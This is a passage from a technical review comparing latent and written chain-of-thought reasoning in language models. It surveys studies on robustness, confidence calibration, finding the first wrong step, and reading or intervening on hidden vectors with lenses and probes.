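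Latent reasoners did not consistently lose more accuracy than written ones when problems changed. GSM-Hard replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with much larger ones. In the three-billion-parameter model that Fan and colleagues tested, accuracy dropped from 71.5% to 17.0% with written steps, from 60.8% to 14.3% with CODI and from 70.0% to 16.0% with LOTUS. Each method kept a little under a quarter of its original accuracy.

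The evidence from SVAMP, another set of word problems, is mixed. Nearly half of its questions contain a number irrelevant to the solution, and *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* suggests that these numbers are why its method does comparatively poorly there. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, CODI and LOTUS did worse than written reasoning on SVAMP with one billion parameters but better with three billion. *Sep-Latent* (2026) reports that its latent method holds up better than a written baseline on altered versions of maths problems.

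Longer problems are a more plausible weakness, because many latent methods have a fixed number of steps. When Fan and colleagues trained separate versions of LOTUS with fewer loops, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 70.0% with six loops to 52.6% with four and 14.6% with two. GSM8K can't be used to test what happens beyond six steps, since 99% of its solutions are no longer than that. In *Selective Latent Thinking*, the latent model with supervised training solved 6.7% of the problems on the 2024 papers of AIME, a difficult American contest, while the model with written reasoning solved 13.4%. This is only weak evidence that length is the cause, because the problems are also harder and the latent model was ahead after reinforcement learning.

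### Are the failures silent?

A wrong answer does less damage if it comes with a visible sign of low confidence. Latent reasoners still compute a probability for each possible answer, so the claim by Jindong Li and colleagues that they give no estimate of uncertainty is too strong. But that probability is useful only if it tends to be lower when the answer is wrong.

*SanSi* (2026) tracks the confidence of a looped model as it chooses between given options on 8,879 questions. Between the first loop and the eighth, average confidence rose from 0.77 to 0.87 on right answers and from 0.57 to 0.66 on wrong ones. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, rose only from 0.760 to 0.795, where 0.5 would be guessing.

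The model is on average clearly less confident when it is wrong, so these failures are not silent. But it is often still fairly confident in its wrong answers, and extra loops hardly help to distinguish them from correct ones. Confidence in wrong answers grows with more loops, perhaps partly because the loops correct the errors the model was least sure of, which would raise the average confidence of the errors that remain.

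Extra loops do not always improve accuracy either. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), the looped model Ouro did worse with six loops than with the four used in training. The study also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The average mismatch barely changed with more loops in two other models, Parcae (from 0.054 to 0.060) and Rec-OLMo (from 0.086 to 0.083). These figures are for predicting the next word of a maths prompt, so they may not apply to final answers.

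Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *When Shallow Wins*, directly counted silent failures in 44 of 500 answers to GSM8K problems (8.8%). The figure is hard to interpret because they measured confidence by how similar the model's hidden states were across two runs on the same question, and a model can be stable but wrong. Judging by their counts, answers that met their criteria for stable reasoning were slightly less likely to be correct (56 of 100, or 56%) than the rest (249 of 400, or 62%).

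They also used an ordinary Qwen2.5-Math-7B and treated its standard output as latent reasoning, but a model tuned for mathematics may well write out its working without being told to. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) tests silent answering more strictly in 29 models. In one condition, the researchers ask for only the answer. In another, they write the opening of the answer and stop the model after 16 tokens, which leaves almost no room for written working.

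Low confidence during the latent steps appears to be a poor warning of error, although it can be measured earlier than confidence in the answer. *ThinkRouter* (2026) examines Soft Thinking, a method in which the model feeds back a blend of likely words instead of picking one. Runs that ended in a wrong answer tended to have fewer low-confidence steps than runs that ended in a right one, so a check for low-confidence steps would, if anything, flag the correct runs more often.

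*LaTER* (2026) gives an example from a method that reasons in vectors first and then in text. The model had to count the ways of filling a grid of digits. Its uncertainty stayed low throughout the latent part, but it answered 66 instead of 81. In the written part, it treated the last block as settled once it had chosen the first two, and so left out a factor of 6³ for the order of the digits within the blocks. The same model got the problem right when it wrote out all its reasoning. The written part shows the missing factor, but not whether the mistake was already present in the vectors or arose only when the model began to write.

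Written reasoning can also make models overconfident. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) finds that when small models reason for longer about questions designed to mislead them, their confidence can rise without a matching rise in accuracy. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) finds that in models that handle images as well as text, writing out the reasoning usually made the probability they assigned to their answers less well calibrated. However, it improved the calibration of another measure, agreement between repeated attempts, in all 16 comparisons.

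A model that reasons in writing can produce different attempts at the same question because it can pick different words each time. Coconut computes the same vectors whenever it is given the same question, so *NoisyCoconut* (2026) adds noise to make the runs differ and uses their agreement as a measure of confidence.

On confidence alone, then, latent reasoning doesn't look clearly worse than written reasoning. The larger difference is that written reasoning leaves steps to check.

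### Finding the first wrong step in text

Written steps can be hard to check because a mistake can look fine when it first appears. Suppose a solution to the pencil problem correctly calculates that there are 36 pencils, then states that the 8 pencils come out of each pack, and concludes that 36 − 24 = 12 are left. The mistake is the claim that 8 pencils come out of each pack, which can easily pass as a paraphrase of the question. A reader who expects 36 − 8 will instead object to the subtraction, even though 36 − 24 is 12.

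Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, built a method called PRO around this problem. It prompts a language model to check a solution in several stages:

1. Check whether each step follows from the question and the steps before it.
2. Check whether each step supports the one after it. If it passes the first check but fails this one, split the two steps into smaller pieces and look again.
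3. List up to five steps where the error could have started.
4. Rewrite each of these steps and see whether the inconsistency goes away.
5. Choose the most likely origin.

They prove that adding the second check never makes the first flag come later. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the check only adds reasons to flag a step. Experiments are needed to show whether the method finds the true origin of a problem.

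They tested it on 400 solutions to GSM8K problems in which people had marked the first error, and on 450 pieces of medical reasoning, half of them sound and half with a deliberately inserted error. The table gives the percentage of flawed solutions in which each method named exactly the right step. "Whole" means the model judged the entire solution at once.

| Checking model | Maths, whole | Maths, PRO | Medical, whole | Medical, PRO |
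|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7 | 76.8 | 27.1 | 38.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.6 | 70.5 | 11.6 | 27.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.7 | 80.7 | 44.9 | 42.2 |

With a good method, models can find the first error in roughly 70% to 80% of flawed school-maths solutions. Errors in medical reasoning are much harder to find, perhaps because each statement can sound sensible even after the diagnosis has gone wrong.

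The benefit of looking beyond the first suspicious step is smaller than the table suggests. On the maths problems, PRO scored only 0 to 6 points higher than GoV, a method that only works forwards through the solution. The advantage was larger on the medical problems, at 8 to 15 points, but PRO also rejected more of the sound reasoning there. With DeepSeek-V3.2, PRO wrongly found fault with about half of the sound medical solutions.

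The task gets harder as problems get longer. Wang and colleagues also tested both methods on number triangles, an arithmetic puzzle whose length they could vary. Both scored above 98% on the shortest puzzles, but PRO fell to 56.5% and GoV to 46.6% on the longest.

In these experiments, a model checked solutions it had been given. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) instead asked eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters to find errors in their own work. Each model wrote its solution one step at a time. For each solution with a wrong answer, the researchers asked the model to name the first step it couldn't justify from the question and the earlier steps. They then removed that step and everything after it, and let the model continue from there.

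If the model named the first wrong step or an earlier one, the remaining text was free of errors. This happened in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. When the models instead saw the same solution as continuous text and had to quote the mistake, the range fell to 17% to 67%. Dividing the reasoning into clear steps evidently helps, which is a problem for latent reasoning, where the boundaries between steps may not correspond to anything.

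These percentages somewhat overstate how well the models locate errors. A model that always picked its first step would score 100%, although the larger models mostly picked steps close to the right one. The right step is also uncertain, because it comes from three Claude models, which all agreed in only 68% of cases.

Restarting from error-free text led to a correct answer 2.7 times as often as restarting from text that still contained the first error. Some of that difference may come from the problems themselves, since an error that is easy to find may also be easy to fix. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found a ratio of nearly two in a related study of training, where the model returns to the step it has identified as wrong, tries several continuations and learns from the ones that succeed.

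The results were much weaker without an answer key. The models flagged 75.7% of wrong answers but also about a quarter of right ones. The procedure corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong. These results are a good reason to score detection, location and correction separately, as *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) does for GSM8K.

People also find long chains of reasoning hard to check. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) gave nine experienced users a faulty chain and asked them to find the errors and their causes. Several complained that it was too long. Four said they couldn't trace conclusions back to their premises, particularly where the model had revised its earlier reasoning, and some resorted to searching the web.

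Chen and colleagues responded with a tool that maps which sentences depend on which. It looks up factual claims online and passes logical ones to Z3, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises. If it finds conflicting sources or none, it flags the claim and leaves the decision to the user. The 16 people who tried the tool said in interviews that it was helpful, but this is weak evidence of how often they would find the right step.

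No equivalent of these scores can be computed for Coconut or CODI from questions and answers alone. Scoring a search for the first wrong step requires a list of steps and a label marking the first wrong one, and a set of six vectors comes with neither. More fundamentally, PRO would fail because it has to rewrite a suspicious step in words and check whether the rest then makes sense.

### Whether the text drives the answer

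All this assumes that the written steps affect the answer. Wenshuo Wang (2026) argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that most of the reasoning happens in hidden states, even when a model writes out its steps, and that the text shows only part of it. If so, someone searching the text could find a harmless mistake and miss the error that made the answer wrong.

Wenshuo Wang contrasts this view with two others, that the text carries the reasoning and that a model benefits from the extra computation, whatever it writes. On some tasks, replacing the written steps with meaningless filler preserves much of the gain, which fits the extra-computation view and counts against the idea that the text matters. Hidden states can also indicate whether an answer will be right before the model has written the relevant step. Wang concludes that latent reasoning is the best default assumption,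 but that which view is right varies by task.

A result from Jiang and colleagues seems to support the objection. They randomly deleted half of the tokens from complete written solutions to competition problems and asked the model for an answer based on what was left. Accuracy fell only from 92.8% to 90.6%. But the solutions averaged about 3,500 tokens and contained a lot of repetition and checking, so the important numbers probably appeared more than once. Some of the shortened solutions may also still have contained the final answer. The experiment shows that the text is redundant, but not that the model ignores it.

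Inserting wrong steps is a more direct test than removing correct ones. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) does this with 13 models and finds that larger models are much more robust to mathematical errors in the text, but that size helps far less when steps are missing. A large model that reaches the right answer despite a false line may have detected the error, or may never have relied on that line. In either case, a reader who blamed the false line for a later mistake could be wrong.

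Part of a good reply to the objection comes from Wenshuo Wang's own paper. In some systems the text has to carry the reasoning, for example when a separate program calculates the answer from the written steps. A similar point applies to tasks too long for a model to do without writing anything down, where an error in the text is likely to be the error that matters.

Text can also be useful for correction without being a faithful record of the computation. Every written word becomes input to later forward passes, so changing it can change the answer. Samanta and colleagues' restarts were much less likely to succeed when the first error was left in the text, which suggests that such changes do matter. A cleaner experiment would restart each solution twice, once with the first error and once without it, to control for problem difficulty.

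Even if Wenshuo Wang is right, latent errors are no easier to find. Ordinary models would have more of the same problem, because some of their mistakes would also begin in hidden states and appear in the text later, if at all.

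## Decoding experiments: can a hidden step be read well enough to find the mistake?

To look for mistakes that may begin in hidden states, researchers can record every vector a model computes and try to translate it into numbers or words. This works quite well for small models and short arithmetic problems, at least when the model gets the answer right. There is much less evidence about runs that go wrong.

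### Lenses and probes

With the simplest tool, the logit lens, researchers take the output layer that normally turns a model's last hidden state into token probabilities, and apply it to a hidden state *h* from any layer and position:

$$p = \operatorname{softmax}(W \operatorname{norm}(h))$$

Here norm rescales the vector, *W* is the matrix that gives every token its logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If "28" has the highest probability, the state resembles one that would make the model write "28".

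States from early layers may not be in the format that the output layer was trained to read. The tuned lens adds a small correction for each layer, which researchers train so that the reading matches the model's final prediction. This can make early layers easier to read, but it isn't ideal for finding intermediate results, because a lens trained to predict the final output could show 56 when the model had only reached 28.

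Researchers have to train a separate probe for each quantity. To read the number of pencils left, they would record hidden states from thousands of similar problems, label each state with the correct number, and train the probe to predict the label. The probe is usually linear, which means it multiplies the state by a matrix of learned weights and picks the value with the highest score. It can find information that the output layer doesn't reveal, but only about a quantity that researchers chose in advance.

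Suppose a model like Coconut answers 48 to the pencil problem, and a lens shows a clear number at two of its six vectors. A successful reading would look like one of these rows:

| Second vector | Fourth vector | Answer | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 24 | 48 | 3 × 12 |
| 36 | 24 | 48 | 36 − 8 |
| 36 | 28 | 48 | 28 × 2 |

That would be enough to localise the error, but only if the model later uses the numbers the lens shows and the reader knows they should be 36 and 28.

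### Does the model need its vectors?

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) first tested whether a model's answers depend on its latent vectors, then tried to read them. They trained GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model with both Coconut and CODI, stopped the latent reasoning early, and compared the resulting answers with those given after all six vectors. On ProsQA and PrOntoQA, two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no vectors. Replacing each vector with an average over many problems changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

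This casts doubt on the earlier example in which Coconut seemed to consider "lempus" before choosing "rorpus". Dilgren and Wiegreffe believe that if Hao and colleagues had made the model answer immediately, instead of continuing in text, it would have given the same final answer without any vectors. They acknowledge that the model may still search in some way, perhaps while it processes the question. But the candidates a lens finds in the vectors could be largely irrelevant to the answer.

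On GSM8K, the vectors affect accuracy. With GPT-2, replacing them with averages lowered Coconut's score by 26 points and CODI's by 31.5. With Llama, the drops were 5.8 and 25 points. It is less clear how much the vectors help compared with answering directly. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained one Llama model to answer either directly or with CODI's vectors, it scored 36.1% directly and 33.7% with the vectors. Other researchers trained a similar model that scored about five points higher with the vectors.

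### What can be read when the answer is right

For GSM8K, Dilgren and Wiegreffe listed the ten most probable tokens at each vector and searched the lists for a complete correct solution, working backwards from the answer. In the pencil problem, the search would have to find 56 at the end, 28 at an earlier vector and 36 at a vector before that. In the stricter version, numbers from the question, such as the 8 and the 2, also had to appear in the vectors.

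With GPT-2, the looser search found a correct solution in 93% of Coconut's right answers, and the stricter one in 65%. For the other three models, the looser search succeeded in 65% to 71% of right answers and the stricter one in only 8% to 17%. These models apparently keep the results of their calculations in the vectors but not the numbers they started from. As a check, the researchers also searched for solutions to other problems. Even the most successful of five such searches found one in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the lists are not varied enough to fit just any solution.

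Intermediate results sometimes appear at regular positions among the latent vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note from earlier work that in CODI with Llama, the third and fifth vectors tend to hold the first two results of a three-step problem.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used a more artificial task in which they knew every intermediate value. The model starts with one number, multiplies it by the next, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50:

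$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = (s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1) \bmod 50$$

For example, the inputs 6, 9 and 4 give 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which reduces to 5, and then 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. The model was a tiny version of CODI with three layers and six vectors. On two-step problems like this one, the intermediate value was readable at all six vectors. The lens gave it an average probability between 36% and 71%, and a linear probe read it almost perfectly. On three-step problems, both intermediate values usually appeared in the right order, although in some training runs only the later one did.

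Probes also give good results on ordinary models that write out their reasoning. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They trained a separate linear probe for each position, layer and variable on 10,000 problems, then tested the probes on 2,000 others that shared no equations with the training set. They counted a value as readable once a probe was right more than 90% of the time.

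The values that required calculation became readable only after the model had started to write. Before that point, in Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe for B was right 50.5% of the time and the best probe for A 17.9%. During the written solution, both rose above 97%, typically a few tokens before the value appeared in the text. At least on these problems, the models don't seem to settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. This is some evidence against Wenshuo Wang's view that the text shows only part of the reasoning, though these problems are much simpler than most problems people give language models.

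### Longer problems and missing steps

Solutions become harder to read as they get longer. When Coconut with GPT-2 answered correctly, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's looser search succeeded on 99% of two-step solutions and 38% of five-step ones. For CODI with GPT-2, the success rate fell from 85% to 20%.

Liang and Pan found a similar limit. On problems with four or more steps, they could usually read only the last one or two intermediate values from their model. This was still true with 31 steps, and varying the number of vectors from 1 to 20 made little difference. If the only readable value in a five-step problem is the result of the fourth step, and it is wrong, the error could have begun at any of the first four steps.

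They attribute the missing values to how little of the earlier calculation the model needs to retain. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 can give only 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. Ten starting values lead to each result, so most of the earlier calculation no longer matters. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 lose information in this way. With random inputs, an average of fewer than one reversible step follows the last such loss. A model can therefore do fairly well by processing mainly the end of the problem.

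If the divisor is a prime number, such as 41, no multiplier loses information, so every step still matters. With such a divisor, the readable intermediate values disappeared altogether. Liang and Pan found the same pattern in a second task that replaced the arithmetic with arbitrary lookup tables.

The lens found no intermediate values, most likely because CODI never learned to calculate them, not because they were in a form that nobody could read. On problems of up to 31 steps, CODI's accuracy was only 8.7% with a divisor of 41, compared with 44.0% with 50. A model of the same size that wrote out its steps solved all the problems with 41. The result for 49 supports this explanation. Although 49 isn't prime, 42 of its 48 multipliers are reversible, and CODI's accuracy was only 20.0%.

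A correct run can also lack a readable step. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's example about counting three people's crabs, the standard solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46. Coconut got the right total, but 76 did not appear in the lens readings, probably because the model added all three numbers at once. In another example, Coconut seemed to represent 30% as just "30", which the search failed to match with 30/100. The lens also shows only one token at a time, so it works poorly for numbers that span several tokens. Treating every gap in the readings as an error would therefore produce many false alarms.

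### Loops and direct answers

The results are less encouraging for recurrent depth. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Geiping and colleagues' model on calculations with three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2. They told the model to give only the answer and ran its core block 16 times. Besides the logit lens, they used a "coda lens", which passes the hidden state through the model's two final layers before the output layer.

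The results depended heavily on the choice of lens. After the fourth layer of the core block, the logit lens produced words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens produced digits from the same state. After the first layer, the logit lens mostly produced digits, while the coda lens produced general words such as "answer" and "clarification". Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer is special because its output has to serve both the next loop and the final layers. A state that seems unreadable with one lens may therefore be readable with another.

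Lu and colleagues then looked for signs of step-by-step calculation. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, the 6 should become prominent in an early loop and the 7 later. They tested 67 problems that the model got right and in which the intermediate result and the final answer were both single digits. Using the better lens for each layer, they saw both numbers rise quickly through the rankings in the first few loops, with the final answer generally ahead. Around the sixth loop, the two swapped places in most examples. They mention that the model might be revising its answer then, but they don't investigate further.

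This is fairly weak evidence against step-by-step reasoning. The only comparison was with the word "the", so every digit may have risen in the rankings once the model began to predict a number as the answer. A digit that played no part in the problem would have been a better comparison. The model also solved only 19% of the full set of 2,000 problems, so there may not have been much reasoning to find. On GSM8K without written steps, its accuracy rose from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32, and did not improve after that.

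Kudo and colleagues also asked an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B, to give the answer without writing out any steps. It got 77.8% of the problems right, and no probe passed the 90% threshold for either A or B. They take this to mean that when a model can't solve a problem, its hidden states probably don't contain the intermediate answer.

Although the best probes fell short of the 90% threshold, they were right 80.7% of the time for A and 79.2% of the time for B, which the model never wrote down. A probe for the answer was unlikely to reach 90%, since the model itself found the answer only 78% of the time. Separate probe accuracies for right and wrong answers would show whether B was missing when the model failed, or whether the model had found B and then made a mistake in the last step.

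### Why the results differ

| Study | Model | What was readable | What was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | Coconut and CODI, up to 1 billion parameters | A correct solution in 65% to 93% of right answers on GSM8K | Many of the longer solutions |
| Liang and Pan | CODI, three layers | Usually every intermediate value, up to three steps | Early values in longer problems, and all values with prime divisors |
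| Lu and colleagues | Recurrent depth, 3.5 billion parameters | Digits, with a suitable lens for each layer | A clear order of steps |
| Kudo and colleagues | Ordinary models, 3 to 34 billion parameters | Intermediate values during written reasoning | Values above the 90% threshold in direct answers |

Training probably explains much of the disagreement. Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions, which encourages them to calculate the same intermediate numbers as a person would. Liang and Pan tested this by removing parts of CODI's training. They could still read the late intermediate values after removing the distillation term, which ties the hidden states in latent reasoning to those in written solutions, but not after they also removed the task of producing written solutions. Geiping and colleagues' model had no such training for its loops.

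Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the lens may work poorly on models that learn latent reasoning with less guidance from language, for example during pretraining. The easiest models to read may be those that researchers have trained, in effect, to imitate readable reasoning.

The task matters too, since both studies of CODI found that longer problems were harder to read. The effect of model size is much less certain. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved from GPT-2 to Llama, the share of Coconut's solutions that they could verify with a second method (described below) fell by up to 49 points, while CODI's share changed by no more than 8 points. Coconut with Llama also lost the least accuracy when averages replaced its vectors, so perhaps it was harder to read because it relied on them less. The largest latent reasoner in the table, which has 3.5 billion parameters, differs from the others in design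 as well as size.

### Readable values that the model doesn't use

A probe shows that a vector contains some information, but not that the model uses it. In Liang and Pan's two-step problems, the intermediate value was about equally easy to read at all six vectors. Liang and Pan then replaced a vector with one from another problem with a different intermediate value. Replacing the first vector made the model give the other problem's answer 80.1% of the time, but replacing the fifth did so only 0.5% of the time.

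So correcting a wrong number at the fifth vector would almost never have changed the answer. The fifth vector seems to hold a spare copy of the number. When the researchers stopped the answer position from using the other vectors, the model still answered correctly in 47% of cases using the fifth alone.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe express the same reservation about their own results, since finding a correct solution in the vectors doesn't prove that the model followed it.

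### Reading the runs that go wrong

A method for finding mistakes has to work on faulty runs, but most of the evidence comes from correct ones. Liang and Pan trained and tested their probes only on problems the model had answered correctly, and Lu and colleagues looked for an order of steps only in cases where the model's answer was right.

On a correct run, the number the model has calculated is always the right number, so a probe trained only on correct runs can't learn to tell the two apart. In the pencil problem, the vector might contain traces of both 36 and 8, and the probe might have learned to combine them into 28. If the model mistakenly continued with 24, the probe could still show 28 because it did the subtraction itself, which would hide the error. Training on wrong runs would help only if someone could label them with the number the model actually used, and nobody knows that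 number.

The logit lens needs no training, so it avoids this problem. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied it to wrong answers, and their looser search still found a complete correct solution in 24% to 36% of them, compared with 65% to 93% of right answers. Part of this gap comes from the design of the test. The search requires the correct answer to be among the ten most probable tokens at the end, which is automatically true of right answers but true of only about half of the wrong ones.

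One example comes close to locating a mistake. Bailey receives a $5 weekly allowance for eight weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at the start. The correct answer is 100 − 40 = 60, but Coconut answered 140. The lens showed 40 at the second vector and 140 at the fifth. Apparently the model multiplied correctly and then added the 40 instead of subtracting it.

This reading is plausible, but the addition is an inference from the numbers, since Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the vectors rarely reveal which operation the model performs. The right answer, 60, also ranked sixth among the ten most probable tokens, so the search counted this run as containing the correct solution, even though the model had evidently followed a different one.

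On three-step problems built from templates, other researchers found that the correct intermediate values remained highly probable in CODI's vectors even when the final answer was wrong. The model may have made its mistake in the last step, or it may not have used the values at all.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method doesn't require a known solution. It takes the most probable whole number at each vector, looks for calculations that would produce it, and tests each one by changing the question. In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and a friend has 5 fewer. One vector shows 17, which could come from 22 − 5 or from 5 + 22 − 10, since the question also contains a 10. When the researchers changed the 10 to 20, the vector still showed 17, which is evidence against the second calculation.

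They made three such changes for every candidate calculation, on 460 problems with suitable numbers. For Coconut with GPT-2, they could verify a whole solution for 93% of right answers when at least one of the three changes had to have the predicted effect, and for 67% when all three did. Requiring only one is lenient, since even 5 + 22 − 10 passed. For wrong answers, the success rate was up to 62 percentage points lower, so a solution that can't be verified is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong.

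The method helps less with finding the faulty step. If the model misread the pencil problem and removed 12 pencils instead of 8, the method could in principle discover that the 24 came from 36 − 12. But suppose the model attempted 36 − 8 and mistakenly got 24. The method assumes that each number is the exact result of some calculation, so it would try alternatives such as 3 × 8 and 12 × 2. These would probably fail when the question changed, leaving the step unexplained. An unexplained step may be where the model slipped, but the method also fails to explain steps for other reasons, for example when a change to the question leads the model to solve it differently.

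Kudo and colleagues give a few examples from ordinary models that write out their steps. In one, Llama 3.2 3B wrote "B = 0" instead of "B = 4", although the probe had shown the correct 4 at an earlier position. The researchers often saw this pattern in wrong answers. They suggest that the model may confuse numbers it has calculated with numbers from the question because it represents them in similar ways. Tracing an error like this could help with debugging, but they give no figures for how often it works. In these runs, the wrong number was also visible in the text.

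None of these studies measured how often a reader of hidden states would identify the first wrong step. Wang and colleagues were able to score PRO on written solutions with marked or inserted errors. Using a lens to mark errors in the vectors would be circular, since it would assume the lens was reliable. Inserting errors is more promising. Researchers could copy the vector for "24 pencils left" into a run that should have 28, record the later states, and see whether someone who didn't know about the change could find it. The inserted vector might be easier to spot than a natural mistake, though, because it would come from a different problem and might not fit the vectors around it.

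## Intervention experiments: what happens when one hidden step is changed

Finding the number 28 in a vector doesn't show that the model uses it. The most direct test is to change the vector. In an intervention experiment, researchers run a model normally, then rerun it on the same question with one hidden state overwritten. The model computes the later steps from the new state as usual. If the answers differ, the overwrite must have caused the difference, provided the researchers control any randomness in how the model picks its words.

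Researchers could overwrite Coconut's fourth vector during the pencil problem. If the model still answered 56, it could do without the vector's contents. An answer of 7 would show that the vector mattered, but not what it contained. Copying in the fourth vector from a problem in which 24 pencils are left would be more informative. An answer of 48 would then be good evidence that this vector passes on the number of remaining pencils.

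### Removing one step at a time

Zirui Li and colleagues mostly used the simplest overwrite, which sets every number in a vector to zero. They tested Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all with six latent steps. For each question, they zeroed one step, let the model recompute the later ones, and compared the new answer with the original. For each model and task, they calculated every step's flip rate, which is the share of questions whose answer changed when that step was zeroed.

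On GSM8K, the flip rates of several models reached about 0.1 to 0.2 or more. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, they mostly stayed below 0.1. The steps varied in importance, and in several cases the middle ones mattered most. Coconut's answers generally changed more often than CODI's, and the larger models' answers changed less often than the smaller models'.

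Zirui Li and colleagues take the difference between the tasks to mean that arithmetic relies more on latent computation. They may be right, but the answer format could also contribute. A disturbance that would change an answer from 56 to 57 might not be enough to change which multiple-choice option a model picks. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) trained GPT-2 with Coconut on two versions of the same GSM8K problems, one asking for a number and the other offering two options. At successive points in training, they replaced all the latent vectors with random noise. The share of answers that changed rose over training when answers were open-ended, but fell when there were two options. A small share of changed answers on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence of how the model would do the same calculation elsewhere.

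A more basic problem with zeroing is that a vector of zeros is unlike anything the model receives in normal use. The answer could change because the model has lost a number it needed, or because the strange input has disrupted it. Jin and colleagues found an example in a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained with CODI on ProsQA, the puzzles about invented categories. Setting all six vectors to zero changed 36.91% of the answers. Replacing them with their averages over many puzzles changed 0.39%, and replacing them with noise of a normal size changed 1.40%. An average vector also contains no information about the specific puzzle, so most of the effect of zeroing probably came from the strange input rather than the lost information.

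Zirui Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk and compared six kinds of overwrite on CODI with Llama, including averages and added noise. The weaker changes flipped fewer answers, but the same steps tended to have the largest effects, so their ranking of the steps is more trustworthy than the flip rates.

### How a change travels

A flip rate shows whether a step affects the final answer, but not what happens in between. To trace this, Zirui Li and colleagues zeroed step *t*, stopped the latent reasoning at a later step *s*, and read off the model's probabilities for the answer at that point. They did so by feeding in the correct answer one token at a time and recording what the model would have predicted for each token. They then compared these predictions with those from an undisturbed run stopped at the same step:

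$$W_{t,s} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} D_{\text{KL}}\left(p^{(s)}_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid a_{<\ell}) \,\Vert\, p^{(s)}_{do(t)}(\cdot \mid a_{<\ell})\right)\right]$$

The correct answer has *L* tokens, $a_{<\ell}$ stands for its tokens before position ℓ, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, and 𝔼 is the average over all questions. The values form an influence matrix. If zeroing step 2 doesn't change the answer the model would give after step 3, then $W_{2,3}$ is zero.

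Six steps form 15 pairs of an earlier and a later step, and five of those pairs are adjacent. If every pair had the same influence, the adjacent pairs would account for a third of the total. In models that Zirui Li and colleagues had trained to write out their reasoning, adjacent pairs accounted for at least 60% on GSM8K, so changing a written step mainly affected the next one. In Coconut and CODI, the adjacent pairs' share was markedly lower, and more of the influence appeared at the last two steps. Coconut's early steps often affected the final step most, while CODI's pattern varied more from model to model.

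Zirui Li and colleagues describe these long-range effects as skip connections. Coconut's design allows such connections, since each new vector can draw on all the earlier ones. But the matrix only measures effects on the answer. If the model first forms an answer at step 6, a change at step 1 could pass through every step in turn and still not show up until then. In the matrix, this would look like a jump from step 1 to step 6.

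The comparison with written reasoning isn't exact either. For written reasoning, the researchers represented each step by the last-layer state at its final token. In ordinary text generation, that state affects later text only through the token the model picks from it, which is the first token of the next step. In Coconut, the whole vector becomes the next input. This may explain some of the difference between the two patterns, although it is hard to say how much.

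### Looking for the first wrong step

If latent steps do skip ahead, the usual way of finding an error no longer works. A person checking a written solution reads it in order and stops at the first line that doesn't follow. This works because each line mostly depends on the one before, so the lines after a mistake tend to be wrong too.

A model might solve the pencil problem in an unusual way, by doubling the total number of pencils and subtracting 16, which is what the 8 missing pencils would have brought in. With 36 pencils, this gives 72 − 16 = 56. If the second vector holds 32 instead of 36, the last step reads it directly and calculates 64 − 16 = 48. The fourth vector could still hold a correct 28 that the model worked out separately and never used. Someone who read 28 there would conclude that everything up to that point was correct and blame the final multiplication, 28 × 2, which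 the model never performed.

Intervention experiments don't easily locate an error, because the step where a change corrects the answer may be several steps away from the mistake. An experimenter could replace each vector in turn with the matching one from a correct run and see which replacement restores the correct answer, 56. But if the sixth vector from the correct run already encodes 56, inserting it would restore the answer wherever the error began.

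Replacing any single step may also have little effect. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI on one question while copying in hidden states from a run on another. They measured how far this moved the model's output towards that of the other run. On GSM8K, copying the state at one latent position had a small effect, while copying the states at all of them had a large one. The information that determines the answer seems to be spread over several steps, so repairing an error might require changing them all.

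### Early answers and late commitment

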